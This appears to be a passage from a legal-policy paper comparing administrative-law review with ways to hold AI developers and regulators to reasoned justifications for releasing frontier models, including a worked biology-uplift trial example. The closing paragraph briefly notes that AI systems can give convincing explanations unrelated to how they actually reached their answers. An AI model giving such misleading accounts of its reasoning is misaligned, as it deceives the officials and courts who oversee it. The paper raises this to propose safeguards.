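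A more recent study, *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law* (Walker and Saywell, 2021), found something similar in immigration cases. It used freedom-of-information requests to get the agency's later decisions in 213 cases that courts had remanded. The immigrants won at least some of the relief they wanted in 50.7 per cent of cases and lost in 20.7 per cent, and the rest were hard to classify. The immigration appeals board discussed the court's reasoning in nearly 80 per cent of its decisions. The process took 2.2 years on average.

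Neither study had a comparison group, so some of the winners might have won without the court's help. Some remands achieve very little. Ridgway (2018) describes the court that hears veterans' benefit claims, which avoided the merits in 80 per cent of the cases it sent back. Decades of data show much longer delays and no change in how often the veterans' board granted claims. A remand is probably more useful when the court says what was wrong with the decision, but the veterans' and immigration systems differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to prove it.

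Much also depends on whether the agency wants to act. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, suspect that without a specific court order an agency has almost as much freedom after a remand as before. The EPA reissued its power-plant finding within a year of *Michigan*, in the last year of a president who supported the finding. By contrast, the EPA still hadn't given a final answer to a 2007 petition to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos when a court gave it a deadline of March 2017.

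### Judges' politics

The study of judges' politics that Bolinder cites covered 653 rulings on the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board between 1996 and 2006. Sunstein and Miles (2009) explain in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* that they counted an agency decision as liberal if a company challenged it and as conservative if a union or public-interest group did. They then read every case and reversed the label in fewer than a dozen.

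Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, found that the partisan gap was widest when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. They suggested softening hard-look review. Strauss, a Columbia law professor, replied that *State Farm* had set up a more reasonable relationship between courts and agencies than they thought.

In a companion set of 253 rulings on how agencies read statutes, Democratic appointees upheld 70 per cent of decisions made under Democratic administrations and 61 per cent of those made under Republican ones. Republican appointees upheld 59 per cent under Democratic administrations and 68 per cent under Republican ones. Judges were thus about nine points more likely to uphold decisions made under their own party, but judges of both parties still upheld most decisions. Sunstein and Miles think panels with appointees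 of both parties would reduce the effect. Such panels would be easy to arrange for a new AI tribunal.

### Does review slow agencies down?

The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that fear of litigation had "ossified" rulemaking, with agencies constantly "looking over their shoulders" at the courts. The standard example was NHTSA, which had supposedly given up on new safety rules after losing in court in the early 1970s.

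Coglianese's *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (2002) checked McGarity's ossification claim against the size of the federal rulebook. The rulebook grew from 72,740 pages in 1976 to 132,112 in 1996, and NHTSA's car safety rules grew faster, from 218 pages to 484. Page counts are a crude measure, because defensive drafting also makes rules longer. Jason and Susan Yackee later looked at timing as well, using Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990, and found only weak evidence of ossification. Pierce replied that McGarity's claim was about economically important rules, and that few of the rules they studied were economically important.

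Both sides may be right about different rules. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives a recent example of a slow rule. The EPA took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to change a single number in its standard for fine-particle pollution. A rule on frontier AI would attract the same kind of well-funded opposition, so McGarity's warning probably applies to it.

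### How often agencies have lost since 2017

The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked lawsuits over the first Trump administration's regulatory decisions and found that agencies lost, or backed down after being sued, in nearly four out of five cases. Before that, agencies usually won. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* reports that appeals courts upheld 71 per cent of 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes between 2003 and 2013. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers only legal interpretation and excludes decisions that agencies withdrew.

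The wording of the legal test may explain less of this than lawyers assume. *Deference Realities* (2026) used language models, adapted with the help of legal experts, to analyse court rulings under successive deference rules. It found no consistent link between the rule in force and how often agencies won. This may be because agencies take more risks when they expect lenient judges, which would keep their success rate steady even if the rule affected their behaviour.

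### Objections to the analogy

Developers are private companies and owe the public no general duty to explain themselves, but legislatures often impose such duties on companies whose products can hurt other people. Chemical and pesticide makers have to submit safety data, and SB 53 and the EU code already require developers to document a good deal. A duty on developers need not include every requirement that binds a government. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) take from English administrative law the idea of keeping records at every stage of a decision, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects. They apply it to companies but expressly decline to hold them to public-sector standards.

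The free-speech objection is more serious in the United States, where the Ninth Circuit accepted it in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The trial judge had treated the reports as ordinary factual business disclosures. The appeals court disagreed, because the reports did not advertise anything and made companies reveal their opinions on contentious political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and held that X would probably win. It suggested that California could have asked whether a company moderated a category of posts without requiring a definition. In a 2025 settlement, the state agreed not to enforce those reporting provisions.

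A developer's view of whether its own model is safe is less political than a definition of hate speech, and it concerns a product the developer sells, so a court could distinguish the two. Sending the justification to an official would not be enough by itself, since X's reports went to the Attorney General, who had to publish them. The safest law would require the developer to report measurements, the threshold and the safeguards it considered, and could leave a regulator to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

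Legal drafting can't fully solve the problem of slow review. A 2.2-year remand would outlast most models. But a ruling that a certain kind of test is too weak would still apply to the next model, and much of the benefit of review comes from how people act when they expect it. A late ruling can also restrict a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not copies that people have downloaded.

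Outsiders may also be unable to sue in federal court, since a future AI catastrophe has not yet injured anyone. A legislature could still let anyone petition a regulator, or give a scientific panel the right to appeal to a board.

Finally, companies may write for the judge instead of the reader. Caputo reports that agencies already answer comments "with an eye toward remand risk rather than clarity". A developer with good lawyers would do the same. Cobbe and colleagues warn of "strategic opacity", in which an organisation hides what matters by disclosing too much or presenting it badly. A reviewer can limit this by asking specific questions, such as which tests the model failed, and by rerunning some of the tests. These steps can't eliminate the problem, and agencies still write this way after decades of review.

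### One release before four reviewers

Suppose a developer regards a model as dangerous if it raises the share of novices who can complete a difficult biology planning task by more than 10 percentage points. The developer tests 40 novices. Of the 20 who use the model, 5 succeed, and of the 20 who don't, 4 succeed. The rise is 5 points, from 20% to 25%, so the developer releases the model to everyone. In its written justification, the developer admits that the trial was small but adds that two biologists read the answers and saw no serious help.

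Before the release, an outside researcher objected that the trial was too weak and that the developer had ignored a stronger safeguard, which was to let only vetted users ask biology questions. The developer's framework lists that safeguard, but the justification does not mention it.

The researcher is right about the trial. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.26,

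or 26 points. The true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 31, three times the threshold. If the measured rise stayed at 5 points, the developer would need about 530 people in each group to rule out a rise above 10.

Assume that the law holds the developer to the same duties as a public body and lets the researcher challenge the release.

Under hard-look review, the developer would probably lose because it didn't explain why it passed over vetted access. Like airbags in the seat-belt case, vetted access was an option already in the decision-maker's own document. A judge would be less likely to reject the trial, since the developer acknowledged its size and offered some other evidence. The court would send the decision back, and the same release might well survive if the developer then added a page explaining that vetting would shut out thousands of students and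 researchers.

The developer would probably win under manifest-error review. The researcher would have to show that the conclusion was implausible, and a best estimate of 5 points makes it plausible enough. The titanium dioxide companies won because the experts had overlooked a relevant factor, but this developer mentioned the small sample. The missing safeguard would matter if the statute required the developer to consider alternatives, as the chemicals law did for chromium trioxide.

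A board of appeal with a statistician and a biologist would rule against the developer because a trial of 40 people could not show whether the model was below the threshold. It would also ask what the two biologists had looked for. An extra page about students would not change its view of the evidence. The board might find a trial with more than 1,000 novices impractical and suggest a better-designed task. If it had the powers of ECHA's board, it could replace the decision with its own and limit biology questions to vetted users in the meantime.

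An impact statement would require the developer to publish the margin of error, compare open release with vetted access and answer the researcher. The developer could then release the model to everyone. Under *Seven County*, a court might not even send back a flawed statement unless there was reason to think the developer would have decided differently.

The board gives the best protection here because the main defect is technical. If the developer had instead run an excellent trial and then lied about why it released the model, a judge who could order it to produce its internal messages would be more useful.

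### Design choices for developers

Before seeing any results, a developer should choose its threshold, the size of its trial and the safeguards it will compare. The calculation above takes a few minutes, and it would have shown in advance that 40 people were too few. Deciding early also makes it harder to pick whichever threshold the model meets.

A developer could adapt Caputo's "Model and System Dossier" for the written record. Caputo designed it for government agencies that use AI to make decisions, such as rulings on disability benefits. The dossier would describe what a system is for, where its data came from, how it performed, how testers attacked it, how staff will monitor it and who is responsible for it. If the agency couldn't fix a weakness, it would have to explain why it was using the system anyway and what the agency would do if something went wrong. That requirement would suit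 a developer's justification for deployment well.

Caputo also proposes a rule for updates. An agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects when a change to a model materially altered its results, its reasoning or the people it affected. A developer could set a similar trigger for its danger tests. For instance, it might reopen the justification whenever an update raised a model's score by more than 3 points or the developer connected the model to a new tool. Because small updates can add up, the developer should measure the change from the version it last justified, not from the most recent one.

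Two weeks before release, the developer could show its draft justification to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement, then publish answers to their main objections with the final version. A two-week wait is a disadvantage in a competitive market, which is why few companies are likely to do this alone. The developer should also name someone outside the product team who can delay the release, because otherwise nobody has to take the answers seriously. To make the document easier to review, it could keep the main argument to ten pages and put the logs in an appendix.

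### Design choices for regulators

Legislators should first decide whether they want a study, a good explanation or a safe result, because a duty to give reasons can't secure a safe result by itself.

Reason-giving duties for AI deployment should also specify what happens when the reasons given are inadequate. Bagley (2017), in *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law*, argues that American courts cancel flawed decisions far too readily, often over errors that did no harm. Leaving the choice of remedy to judges is also becoming less predictable. According to *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, the Supreme Court's recent emphasis on political accountability could undermine the practice of sending a decision back to the agency while leaving it in force.

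If an AI regulator gives inadequate reasons for a decision, whether the decision should stay in force by default while the regulator tries again depends on which mistake is easier to reverse. A restriction could stay for a few weeks at the cost of some lost sales. Leaving an approval in force is riskier, because people could download a model that nobody can recall. A short deadline for the regulator to give adequate reasons would keep it from restricting models indefinitely.

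Regulators will have to rely on auditors for much of the technical work. Caputo suggests "deference to audit", under which a court would presume that an agency's use of AI was technically reasonable if independent auditors had confirmed that it met set standards. Challengers could still win by pointing to a specific flaw. The auditors might come from inside the agency, from the Government Accountability Office or from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

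The same approach could apply to developers, but only if auditors assess whether a test could have detected the danger. In the biology example, an auditor who checked only that the developer had tested 40 people and reported the results accurately would approve the trial. The developer would then get deference for a test that could not support its conclusion. The standards should therefore require auditors to report that assessment, and the regulator should choose the auditors.

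Regulators may use AI themselves. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares this to Congress delegating work to agencies that know more than it does. For example, an AI system might propose the threshold at which a model needs a full risk evaluation, if people gave it a clear principle to follow and an accountable official accepted or rejected the result. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and acknowledges that administrative law fits many AI problems badly.

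An AI system can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and courts can't cross-examine it as they might an official. Caputo's later article recommends checking every citation against the record and testing whether the factors a system names change its answers. A regulator should also avoid using one of a developer's models to judge another, since the two may share blind spots and the developer would have an interest in the result.
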